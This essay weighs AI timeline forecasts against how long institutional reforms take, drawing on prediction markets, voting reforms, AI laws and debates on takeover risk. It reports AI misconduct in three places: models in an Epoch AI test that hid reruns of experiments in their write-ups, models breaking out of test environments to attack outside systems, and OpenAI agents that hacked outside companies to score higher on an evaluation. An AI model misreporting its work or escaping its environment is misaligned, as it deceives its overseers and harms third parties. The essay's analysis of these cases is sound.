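- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.
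- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their forecasts had barely changed. Their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by November as much as they now infer from METR's study.

Forecasts that can shift this much in a few months could shift back. They are still more useful than no forecast, but a plan is fragile if it makes sense only when advanced AI arrives around one forecast's median date.

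In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the Anthropic study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). More research labour has already sped up progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, but Davidson thinks one could still appear later. Such a shortage might give reformers some extra years between the automation of AI research and the arrival of the most dangerous systems.

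Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested more directly whether models can make research advances (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised processors and asked them to invent a training technique. It then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

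Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one invention, so it is better evidence of AI's present limits than of how long those limits will last.

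Coding agents also perform worse on everyday research work than METR's headline figures suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents complete research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%.

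Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that popular forecasts exaggerate. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of only a year and a half at METR's rate. More importantly, Naam claims that the real-world figures are also growing more slowly. If that continues, the delay could stretch to many years. However, Naam has little data from Anthropic, which is where METR's evidence of acceleration comes from.

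Surveys of experts give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction, when AI would outperform experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median answer in spring 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article comparing AI forecasts. With the median 24 years away, a reform that takes ten years has a 75% chance of maturing in time.

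The panel answered before METR's November findings, and similar groups have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This counts against 2050 as a central estimate, although accurate forecasts over 18 months don't guarantee accurate forecasts of when AI will learn the last few jobs.

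Christiano's estimates are close to those of the AI Futures Project. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". A takeover requires very capable AI, so a takeover within three years would mean that such AI had also arrived within three years. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If that chance stayed constant each year, a reform that takes two years to mature would have a 44% chance of doing so before superintelligence arrived, and one that takes ten years would have a 2% chance.

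A ten-year reform thus has a 2% to 75% chance of being finished before advanced AI arrives, depending on the forecast. Recent evidence favours the earlier arrival dates, and the second premise is probably true of reforms that take ten years or more. It is much less certain for reforms that take two years.

The earliest forecasts also depend on development continuing at full speed, but *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Even so, a short pause would help slow reforms only a little. If the median forecast puts advanced AI four years away, a two-year pause would raise the chance that a ten-year reform finishes first from 18% to 25%.

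### Benefits before a reform matures

The third premise implies that a reform is worthless until it is complete. This is true of some reforms, such as a new voting system, which changes little until the first election under it. Other reforms help from the start. For example, a ministry that begins asking trained forecasters for probabilities can make a better decision that same year.

Suppose the benefit of a ten-year reform grows steadily, by a tenth of the full amount each year. If the median time until advanced AI is four years, the reform will on average have reached 48% of its full benefit when advanced AI arrives. A two-year reform that grows in the same way will have reached 85%. To be the better choice, the slower reform now needs less than twice the full benefit of the faster one, instead of four times. Reformers can therefore make the deadline matter less by choosing projects whose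 early stages are useful by themselves.

An unfinished reform can also do harm. Venezuela's criminal code took effect before the police were ready for it, and if advanced AI had arrived at that stage, the country would have been better off without the reform.

Reform is most likely to bring early benefits in institutions that already deal with AI. *AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay that draws mainly on British government, points out that states are already writing the strategies and founding the institutions that later AI decisions will rest on. A regulator that starts with expert staff and some independence from ministers can make better decisions from its first year, even if the rest of government doesn't change.

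The essay also recommends arrangements that people can correct as they learn more. Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, sets carbon targets but leaves open how to meet them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences. But the essay warns that institutions improve slowly, through years of mistakes and adjustments, and it urges great caution about entirely new processes such as giving votes different weights by age. Its case for early benefits therefore supports familiar improvements to AI policy more than the radical experiments that Wagner wants.

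The third premise may allow reform too much time, because the most important decisions could come before advanced AI does. Christiano told Patel that governance is probably not mature enough to notice when AI development starts to go wrong and respond properly. If the decisive choices come two years before advanced AI, a reform that takes ten years would have to start twelve years before AI arrives. With a median arrival time of four years, its chance of maturing in time would fall from 18% to about 13%. But a reform that matures late could still help if people go on making important decisions after advanced AI arrives.

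### Delays in direct work on AI risk

Direct work on AI risk also takes time to have an effect. A student who starts a doctorate to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, may contribute little for several years. A finished technique reduces risk only once AI companies use it, and they may first have to test it on larger models and change how they train their next one.

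Protecting models from theft is mostly an engineering and management problem, but it also takes time. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI companies would need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to fix their security. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until then, because a rival could otherwise steal the results and race ahead while the companies slowed down for safety.

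Direct work on alignment may also come too late. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better ways of grading models' work should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. Some alignment work may also go out of date, since a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

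AI could shorten these delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and the company hopes to use such systems for safety research. But AI progress would also speed up, so the deadline would move closer. The Epoch AI experiment also suggests that people would have to check the results carefully. A model that exaggerates the success of a training technique might do the same with a safety technique, where the mistake could do far more harm.

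For the fourth premise, it is more accurate to claim only that much direct work has a shorter lag, and that is often enough for the argument. If the median time until advanced AI arrives is four years, a one-year safety project has an 84% chance of finishing in time, so a ten-year reform would have to do almost five times as much good to match it. If the safety project took five years, the reform would have to do only 2.4 times as much good.

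Quick work is thus more likely than slow work to be finished in time, whether it is technical or institutional. On Christiano's one in three chance per year, a student who starts a five-year doctorate in alignment today has a 13% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives, while a government that needs two years to set up an office for testing AI models has a 44% chance.

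## How long institutional reform takes in practice

Institutional reforms have taken from a few weeks to several decades to affect important decisions, and some have never affected them. The reform lag includes the time a legislature or company needs to adopt a change and the time before anyone relies on it. The date when work began is the hardest to determine, because an idea may circulate for years before someone who can carry it out starts working on it.

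| Reform | Work began | Adopted | Affected important decisions | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first prediction market | 2004 | 2005 | Rarely | Prompted action on one senior hire; closed in 2011 |
| US intelligence prediction market | By 2010 | 2010 | No clear case | One or two citations a year in finished reports; closed in 2020 |
| Approval voting in Fargo, North Dakota | About 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | Three city elections; banned in 2025 |
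| Ranked-choice voting in Alaska | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | State and congressional elections |
| Welsh law on future generations | 2011 | 2015 | Arguably 2019 | How public bodies plan |
| Charter cities in Honduras | 2011 | 2013 | Not nationally | A few small zones; law repealed in 2022 |
| Bank of England independence | 1992 | May 1997 | June 1997 | Who sets interest rates |
| US National Defense Research Committee | Early 1940 | June 1940 | Late 1940 | Wartime weapons research |
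| UK Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | April 2020 | Mid-2020 | Which vaccines Britain bought |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | 2024, to a limited extent | Testing of new AI models |
| EU AI Act | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 | Legal duties of AI developers |

### Accurate forecasts that managers and officials ignored

Companies have long experimented with prediction markets. Robin Hanson built what was probably the first corporate one in 1990, for 18 people at a software startup, according to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Google opened a much larger market to its employees in April 2005, and about a fifth of them placed bets over the next three years. Its probabilities were mostly reliable, though traders were too optimistic about Google itself.

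The market did influence at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post, and traders gave it little chance of succeeding in the seventh. Executives then "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire on time. But Bo Cowgill, who started the market, told Schwarz that the team never promoted it to managers as a decision-making tool. They hoped to turn it into a public product, and when that failed they closed it.

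Schwarz designed a second prediction market at Google in 2020 to influence decisions. By late 2022, 15,000 employees had bet on it, but managers still made little use of the forecasts. The staff who predicted how many computers Google would need mostly accepted that the market would be more accurate. They cared more about forecasts that many teams could understand and adjust, and their own forecasting process also gave them a quiet way to settle which parts of the company deserved scarce computing power. At Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, a vice-president told Schwarz that a market would help divisions share safety data, which was a problem because the division wanted to restrict that data.

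The American government had a similar experience. The defence research agency DARPA began work on a prediction market on geopolitical events in 2001 and dropped it in 2003, after members of Congress objected that people could profit from predicting terrorism (Atlas Institute, 2026). In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where traders used points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

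In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared this market with traditional intelligence reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened than the reports' were. A reply, *Too soon to tell*, argues that the comparison cannot settle which method is better. One reason it gives is that analysts have to answer for their judgements in a way that traders do not, which may make analysts too cautious.

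From 2010 to 2015, the agencies also funded a forecasting competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, in which research teams tried to find the best way to combine probabilities that participants stated directly. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained forecasters to avoid common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened, put them in teams, and gave extra weight to the best forecasters' answers. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the project beat the classified market by 25–30%.

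Few intelligence reports used either method. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes. One estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. None knew of any attempt to include results from prediction polls, the method that won the competition, in a finished report. No agency took permanent responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then returned it to the research agency that had developed it, whose leaders thought running a mature system was outside their job.

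The interviewees' explanations suggest that more evidence of accuracy would have helped only a little. Samotin and colleagues linked 60% of the interviews to bureaucratic politics, such as experts' reluctance to see their status fall, and 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Doubt or ignorance about the platforms' accuracy came up in 48%, and difficulty of use or a lack of transparency in only 8%. These percentages are rough because the researchers found interviewees mostly through their own contacts.

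Ciocca and colleagues list 14 American government forecasting programmes that began between 1994 and 2021. Eleven had closed by 2022, and the intelligence market had also lost its funding. The failure was that agencies seldom took over what the researchers had built. The closures alone don't show failure, because many of the programmes were research projects that nobody intended to run forever.

There are exceptions. The American think tank CNAS (2017) describes a State Department bureau that used the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, and Ciocca and colleagues regard Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform, as a success. But mwstory, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that few organisations have set up such systems and most of those have abandoned them.

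Public prediction markets have since grown enormously, without a comparable effect on decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026) recalls that 22 economists called on governments in 2008 to free these markets from needless restrictions. Large markets on important world events now exist. Astral Codex Ten's blogger had predicted that they would revolutionise society, but writes in *Mantic Monday*, "I don't feel revolutionized." Thirty-six years after Hanson's first corporate market, people can get good forecasts on many subjects, but few institutions have to act on them or even explain why they disagree.

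### Voting reforms can be quick to adopt and quick to lose

Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters in Fargo adopted it by ballot measure in 2018 and used it in the city elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024, according to Daily Kos (2025). North Dakota's legislature passed a ban in 2023, which the governor vetoed, but a new governor signed one in 2025. "The people of Fargo liked approval voting," the mayor told KFGO, a local radio station, but the city accepted the decision. The city had little choice because the bill containing the ban, *House Bill No. 1297* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2025), also changed the law on what cities and counties may decide for themselves.

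Ranked-choice voting has met similar resistance. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. No state banned this method before 2022, according to IVN (2024), a news site that covers election reform. By October 2026, 19 states had banned it and only three used it in state elections, according to Skinner (2026), in *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting*. Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that most of the 2025 bills on the subject would have allowed or required ranked-choice voting, but no state legislature expanded it that year and six banned it.

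Alaska is the best case for the reformers. Voters there approved ranked-choice general elections and open primaries in 2020, about a year after the campaign began, and first used them in 2022. A repeal attempt failed by only 743 votes in 2024. A second failed in November 2026 by more than 18,000 votes on the unofficial count, according to *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026). The wider margin suggests the system may be getting safer from repeal over time.

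The effects of Alaska's voting system on government are harder to establish. The new governor won a majority of first choices in 2026, so officials did not have to count lower rankings in that race. Supporters say the system rewards politicians who appeal beyond their own party, while critics complain of confusion and manipulation, but neither claim shows whether the state now makes better decisions.

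Reversals also matter, because a reform must still be in force when advanced AI arrives. Suppose a reform takes four years to mature and opponents repeal it five years after that. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year it hasn't yet arrived, with a median of four years, the reform has a 50% chance of maturing first but only a 29% chance of being mature and still in force when AI arrives. Reformers who win quickly by a narrow margin may therefore gain less than their adoption date suggests.

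### Wales and Honduras

In 2011 the Welsh Labour Party promised a law on sustainable development, and in 2015 the Welsh assembly passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The Act requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and take account of future needs. It also created a commissioner who can advise them and review their work but cannot overrule them.

Supporters of the Act often cite the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as the reasons, and the government might have cancelled an expensive and unpopular road without the Act. If the Act did change the decision, the lag was eight years. Critics complain that the Act's duties are too vague to enforce, and a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use them to challenge a school closure. Still, the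 Welsh commissioner has outlasted those of Hungary and Israel, as John and MacAskill would expect of an adviser without a veto.

Honduras attempted a much more radical reform. In 2011 its congress amended the constitution to allow largely self-governing zones. The supreme court struck the scheme down in 2012. Congress then dismissed four of the judges and, in 2013, passed a revised version. Próspera, a privately run zone on the island of Roatán, launched in 2020 with its own business regulations and arbitration courts.

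Two years later a new congress repealed the law. Próspera's backers, who had relied on a promise of long-term legal stability, sought almost $11 billion in compensation from Honduras, and in 2024 the supreme court ruled that the zones were unconstitutional. Próspera shows that founders can set up new rules within a decade of a country first authorising them. But its right to exist has been in dispute for much of its history, so there is little evidence about whether its rules work or whether other governments would copy them.

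### The spread of central bank independence

Central bank independence spread far more successfully. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists argued that politicians who control interest rates are tempted to cut them to create a short boom. Businesses and workers come to expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the result is high inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. A government can avoid this by giving control of interest rates to a central bank with a mandate to keep inflation low.

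New Zealand gave its central bank more independence by law in 1989, after years of high inflation, and dozens of other countries did the same during the 1990s. Some had a strong outside incentive, because a 1992 treaty between European governments required any country joining the single currency to have an independent central bank. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2007* (2006) found that the wish to join the European Union also encouraged Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania to reform their business regulations.

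The measured lag in Britain depends heavily on the starting date. Ed Balls, later an adviser to the Labour politician Gordon Brown, argued for Bank of England independence in a 1992 pamphlet. Labour won the election of 1 May 1997, and Brown, as chancellor, announced the change five days later. In early June the Bank's new committee raised interest rates, a year before the law that formalised its powers took effect. That rise came five weeks after the election, four and a half years after the pamphlet, and about twenty years after the best-known academic paper behind the idea.

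Once Brown had decided, the change could be quick because the Bank of England already had the staff and expertise to set interest rates. He didn't first have to build an organisation or persuade thousands of officials to work differently. A government that wanted to choose its laws by prediction market would have to do both. Independence immediately changed who set interest rates, but economists still disagree about how much it contributed to lower inflation, because inflation also fell in countries whose central banks had not changed.

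### Emergency bodies

In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the engineer Vannevar Bush brought President Roosevelt a one-page plan for a committee of scientists to direct weapons research. Bush had worked it out with colleagues beforehand. Roosevelt approved it in about 15 minutes, and the National Defense Research Committee existed by the end of the month. By the end of the year, the committee had set up a laboratory that later developed much of the Allies' radar.

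Bush's next large proposal, in July 1945, was a permanent national foundation to fund science in peacetime. Politicians argued over who should control it, and President Truman vetoed one version in 1947 because its director would not have answered to him. Congress finally created the National Science Foundation in 1950, almost five years after Bush proposed it. The same well-connected reformer had needed only a few weeks during the war. However, the peacetime body was permanent, so people had more reason to fight over its design.

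Britain built new institutions quickly during the covid-19 pandemic. The government announced its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. By July the taskforce had agreed to buy 30 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine, and the first patient received a dose on 8 December. The government also set up NHS Test and Trace within months, with a planned budget of £37 billion over two years, but a parliamentary committee later found no clear evidence that it had made a measurable difference to the pandemic.

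These bodies had narrow tasks, large budgets and a head of government who wanted them to succeed. Broader reforms to how a society makes decisions rarely have any of these advantages. Emergency bodies are also usually temporary, so they are better evidence of how fast a government can create a new organisation than of how fast it can change its habits.

### Institutions and laws for AI

The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a specialist body quickly without a war or a pandemic. Ministers announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In November they turned it into a permanent institute, originally named the AI Safety Institute. It published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced. Later that year, it and its American counterpart tested a new Anthropic model before release.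 The institute started so quickly partly because it did not need a new law, but without one it had to rely on companies to give it access voluntarily.

Laws that bind companies have taken longer. Ursula von der Leyen promised European legislation on AI in July 2019, shortly before becoming president of the European Commission, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses of AI began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, six years after her promise.

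The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 in most cases. On that timetable, a central part of the law would apply more than six years after the Commission proposed the law. But the long process allowed legislators to adapt. The 2021 proposal contained little about general-purpose models, and legislators added rules for them during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT.

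California was quicker. The governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, and the state passed its law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025. A year later, officials were still making important choices about how to implement it, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

The draft American SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet official safety standards. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call the delay the bill's biggest problem. If the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year stayed at Christiano's estimate of one in three, most of the Act would have a 54% chance of starting before superintelligence arrived, even if Congress passed it today.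 The emergency power is a sensible exception to the delay, because a government can block one dangerous model before it has built a system of standards and inspections.

The executive branch can act faster than Congress. President Trump announced a task force on superintelligence in October 2026, and by early December his administration had given AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. The administration may be able to drop that deadline just as quickly.

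### Whether crises speed up prepared reforms

Every's *After automation* claims that institutional change tends to come in reaction to a crisis, citing the US tax agency, which the Senate forced to improve its telephone service after hearings in 1998. This is too strong as a general rule, because Fargo, Wales and the Bank of England all changed without an immediate emergency.

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period in which a reform has an unusually good chance. In his account, a window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. Either a crisis or a change of government can open one. *Doing Business 2007* found that the window for reform was a new government's first 15 months, which fits the Bank of England's case. However, that finding concerns business regulation,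 which a government can often improve without changing who holds power.

Bush's committee shows how much a prepared plan can help in a crisis, and American AI legislation offers a recent, less complete example. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan eventually agreed. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, she wrote that the announcement of the cyber abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated the decision. They released a draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that even some people who liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk opposed it because of its limits on states.

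That summer, AI models broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups cited these incidents in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition called for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked the Senate to leave states free to go further. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs citing the same kind of incident and calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The letter may not have influenced the outline, but within six months the incidents and the pressure around them had made the June draft's limits on states seem outdated.

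The incidents have therefore sped up drafting, though Congress has not yet passed any of these bills. Proposals also compete for the same opportunity to legislate. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that adopting a weak draft law which Anthropic circulated in October could end that opportunity, because legislators might then feel they had dealt with the problem. Companies can also afford to keep draft legislation ready, so preparation gives reformers no special advantage.

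A crisis can also stop a well-prepared reform. After the American financial regulator asked for views on prediction markets in May 2008, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly backed a proposal to legalise them, and Google hired a lobbying firm with close ties to the regulator. By the time Google's team went to Washington in March 2010, many people blamed the financial crisis on lax oversight of new financial products. Schwarz reports that the reform lost momentum as Congress moved to tighten financial regulation.

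Preparation is therefore most likely to succeed when a proposal addresses the problem people will be worried about. An accident with an AI model would naturally lead legislators to a draft law on testing AI models, but not to a plan for ranked-choice voting, even if better elections would produce wiser AI policy in the long run. This gives targeted institutional work an advantage over general reform in any crisis that AI causes.

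### What hand-picked cases cannot show

Famous cases make reform look faster than it is, because people remember successes like Bush's committee and forget the one-page plans that presidents rejected or never read. Suppose twenty campaigns begin in the same year, four succeed after five years, and the other sixteen never do. A historian who studies only the successes will conclude that reform takes five years, but someone starting a similar campaign has only a one in five chance of succeeding.

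Cases can also make reform look harder than it is. Writers who want to explain failure choose spectacular examples, such as the Honduran zones, while thousands of small administrative improvements go unrecorded. A few cases also can't separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of the type of reform. Wartime governments mostly create temporary bodies with one task, and such bodies might be fairly quick to set up in peacetime too, as the UK AI Security Institute was.

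Lists of reforms are more informative when they include failures. DellaVigna and colleagues' list of changes that American cities had tested includes the many that the cities never adopted. Ciocca and colleagues' list of government forecasting programmes is also better evidence than the Good Judgment Project alone, because it includes projects that few people have heard of. Both lists suggest that producing a good method is much easier than getting an institution to use it. Neither list measures how often reformers who aim to change national decisions succeed within a given number of years, which is the figure a funder most needs.

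The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* gives the best-known comparative estimates of how long whole governments take to improve. It calculated how long the twenty fastest-improving countries took to move from very weak institutions to reasonably good ones. On average they needed 17 years to get the military out of politics, 20 years to build a working bureaucracy and 27 years to bring corruption under control. Most other countries would take longer. Changing one agency in a rich democracy is much easier, but someone who hopes to raise the general competence of a government should expect it to take closer to these times than to the few weeks that Roosevelt's committee took.

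## Whether a good outcome from AI depends on institutions

Slow reform is worth attempting for the sake of AI only if institutions affect how AI turns out. People who disagree about this tend to see the problem differently. Some see it as technical, in that a few developers have to find a way to make very capable AI pursue the aims they intend. On this view, society's general competence matters little, because a developer that succeeds in time will have systems that can help with everything else, and wise courts and voters could not prevent a bad outcome if every developer failed. Others see the problem as institutional too, because somebody has to recognise that a safe method works, get every capable developer to use it, share it without spreading dangerous knowledge, and decide who may use the resulting systems and for what.

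### The deployment problem

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky discusses what a developer should do when it may soon be able to build extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. He calls this the deployment problem. He assumes that AI could automate science and technology this century, that an AI takeover is a real risk, and that training a model not to misbehave may only teach it to hide its aims.

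Karnofsky hopes that cautious companies and governments will always have enough power to contain incautious ones. To do this they must keep up, so they cannot simply stop building. He lists six kinds of action that would help:

- research on alignment
- testing systems for danger and demonstrating it to others
- avoiding races
- sharing some information widely and keeping some secret
- monitoring dangerous projects around the world
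- deploying safe systems quickly to defend against unsafe ones

Alignment research and much of the testing are technical work. The rest depends largely on what companies and governments agree to do.

Karnofsky thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if building AI safely took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip the extra work. If safety requires every developer to take the precautions, and each decides independently, the chance that they all do falls as the number of developers grows.

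| Chance that each developer takes precautions | All of 3 do | All of 10 do | All of 30 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

With ten developers, a law that raised each one's chance of complying from 90% to 99% would raise the chance that all ten comply from 35% to 90%, even if the safety method didn't improve. The table exaggerates the danger from a single careless developer, since the others might contain the harm. But it suggests that the technical picture fits best when only one or two developers can build dangerous systems.

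Karnofsky's measures depend more on competent people in particular posts than on a wise public. He also warns that a company deciding whether to deploy a system will be tempted to think its own systems are safer than its rivals'. An outside tester could correct that bias directly, whereas a better voting system would do so only indirectly. The deployment problem is therefore a strong argument for institutions that deal with AI and a weaker one for general reform.

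### Soares on humanity's competence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is far more pessimistic. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance that misaligned AI brings ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as advanced AI.) His reason is that many things have to go right:

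- The leading organisation needs enough time, which means that it must be years ahead or that its rivals must be cautious too. Governments must not blunder in ways that stop a careful project.
- Researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
- Managers must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and must keep the technology from leaking.

The requirements for managers would apply even if only one company mattered, so the technical picture cannot leave institutions out altogether.

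Long lists of this kind can mislead, because multiplying many modest probabilities gives a tiny number even when the items tend to succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that they do, and thinks general incompetence connects them. He cites the American response to covid-19, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He writes that his whole argument could collapse if people quickly got far better at dealing with AGI than they seem to be at dealing with anything else.

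An invented example shows why a shared cause matters. Suppose five things must go right and each has a 40% chance. If they are independent, all five go right only 1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity handles AI competently, in which case each thing goes right 95% of the time, and that otherwise each goes right only 16% of the time. Each still has about a 40% chance overall, but all five now go right 23% of the time, nearly always because humanity was competent. Raising the chance of competence from 30% to 40% increases that figure to 31%, while making one of the five things certain to go right increases it only to 24%.

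The result assumes that competence drives all five. If alignment is so hard that even a competent world would probably fail at it, technical research becomes much more valuable by comparison.

Soares's wording suggests that a good outcome depends more on competence about AI than on general competence. A country could keep mismanaging housing and pandemics while its AI companies and regulators learned to recognise a fake safety method. Societies do improve at one thing at a time. Britain, for example, let its central bank set interest rates without first improving the rest of government.

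But Soares's reasoning also gives general reformers some support. He expects failure on AI partly because of failure on covid-19, which makes sense only if the two failures have a common cause. For example, if officials fear blame more than they value results, a new AI regulator that hires the same officials may have the same fault. Soares does not identify the cause, so general reformers cannot learn from his claim what to fix.

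A reader called titotal objected that Soares treats victory by an early rogue AI as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. If people could defeat such systems, they could survive some failures and learn from them. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He noted that in the board game Go, a professional last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional. Go has fixed rules and needs no factories or armies, so the example is better evidence of how quickly AI can overtake human skill than of how quickly it could defeat a society.

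### Casper's never-ending struggle and its critics

In an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper expects "a neverending, unsexy struggle" rather than a single decisive moment. Casper argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise AI or the technology will spread. Casper thinks a monopoly is unlikely, because transformative technologies have consistently spread and no country used an early lead in nuclear weapons to take control of the world. Once AI has spread, some developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Alignment makes an AI serve its operator, so it doesn't protect against an operator who wants to do harm.

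Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have largely solved the nuclear "alignment problem", since power stations produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when their owners want them to. The remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. Casper would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness. Casper thinks better alignment may even do some harm by speeding up AI development and making misuse more effective.

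If Casper is right, the argument that reform will come too late is much weaker. A reform that takes fifteen years to mature could still help, because there would be no single date that decided whether AI turns out well.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that the technical problem still has to be solved, because otherwise more and more people will be able to build powerful minds that do not care whether humans live, and will profit from doing so. He thinks humanity can avoid extinction only by never building superintelligence, or by both working out adequate safety practices and ensuring that the relevant people follow them. Similarly, laboratories that study dangerous viruses need some people to invent strict containment methods and others to make sure the laboratories use them. The methods are worth inventing even if a laboratory does not fully follow them.

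If success requires both adequate practices and compliance with them, their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 20% chance that researchers find adequate practices and, if they do, a 35% chance that everyone who matters follows them. The chance of success is then 7%, and doubling either figure would raise it to 14%. Progress on alignment therefore makes good institutions more valuable, and vice versa.

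Casper answered that current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough. A recent incident counts against this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents did this on their own initiative, so the incident does not fit the view that the main danger comes from human operators.

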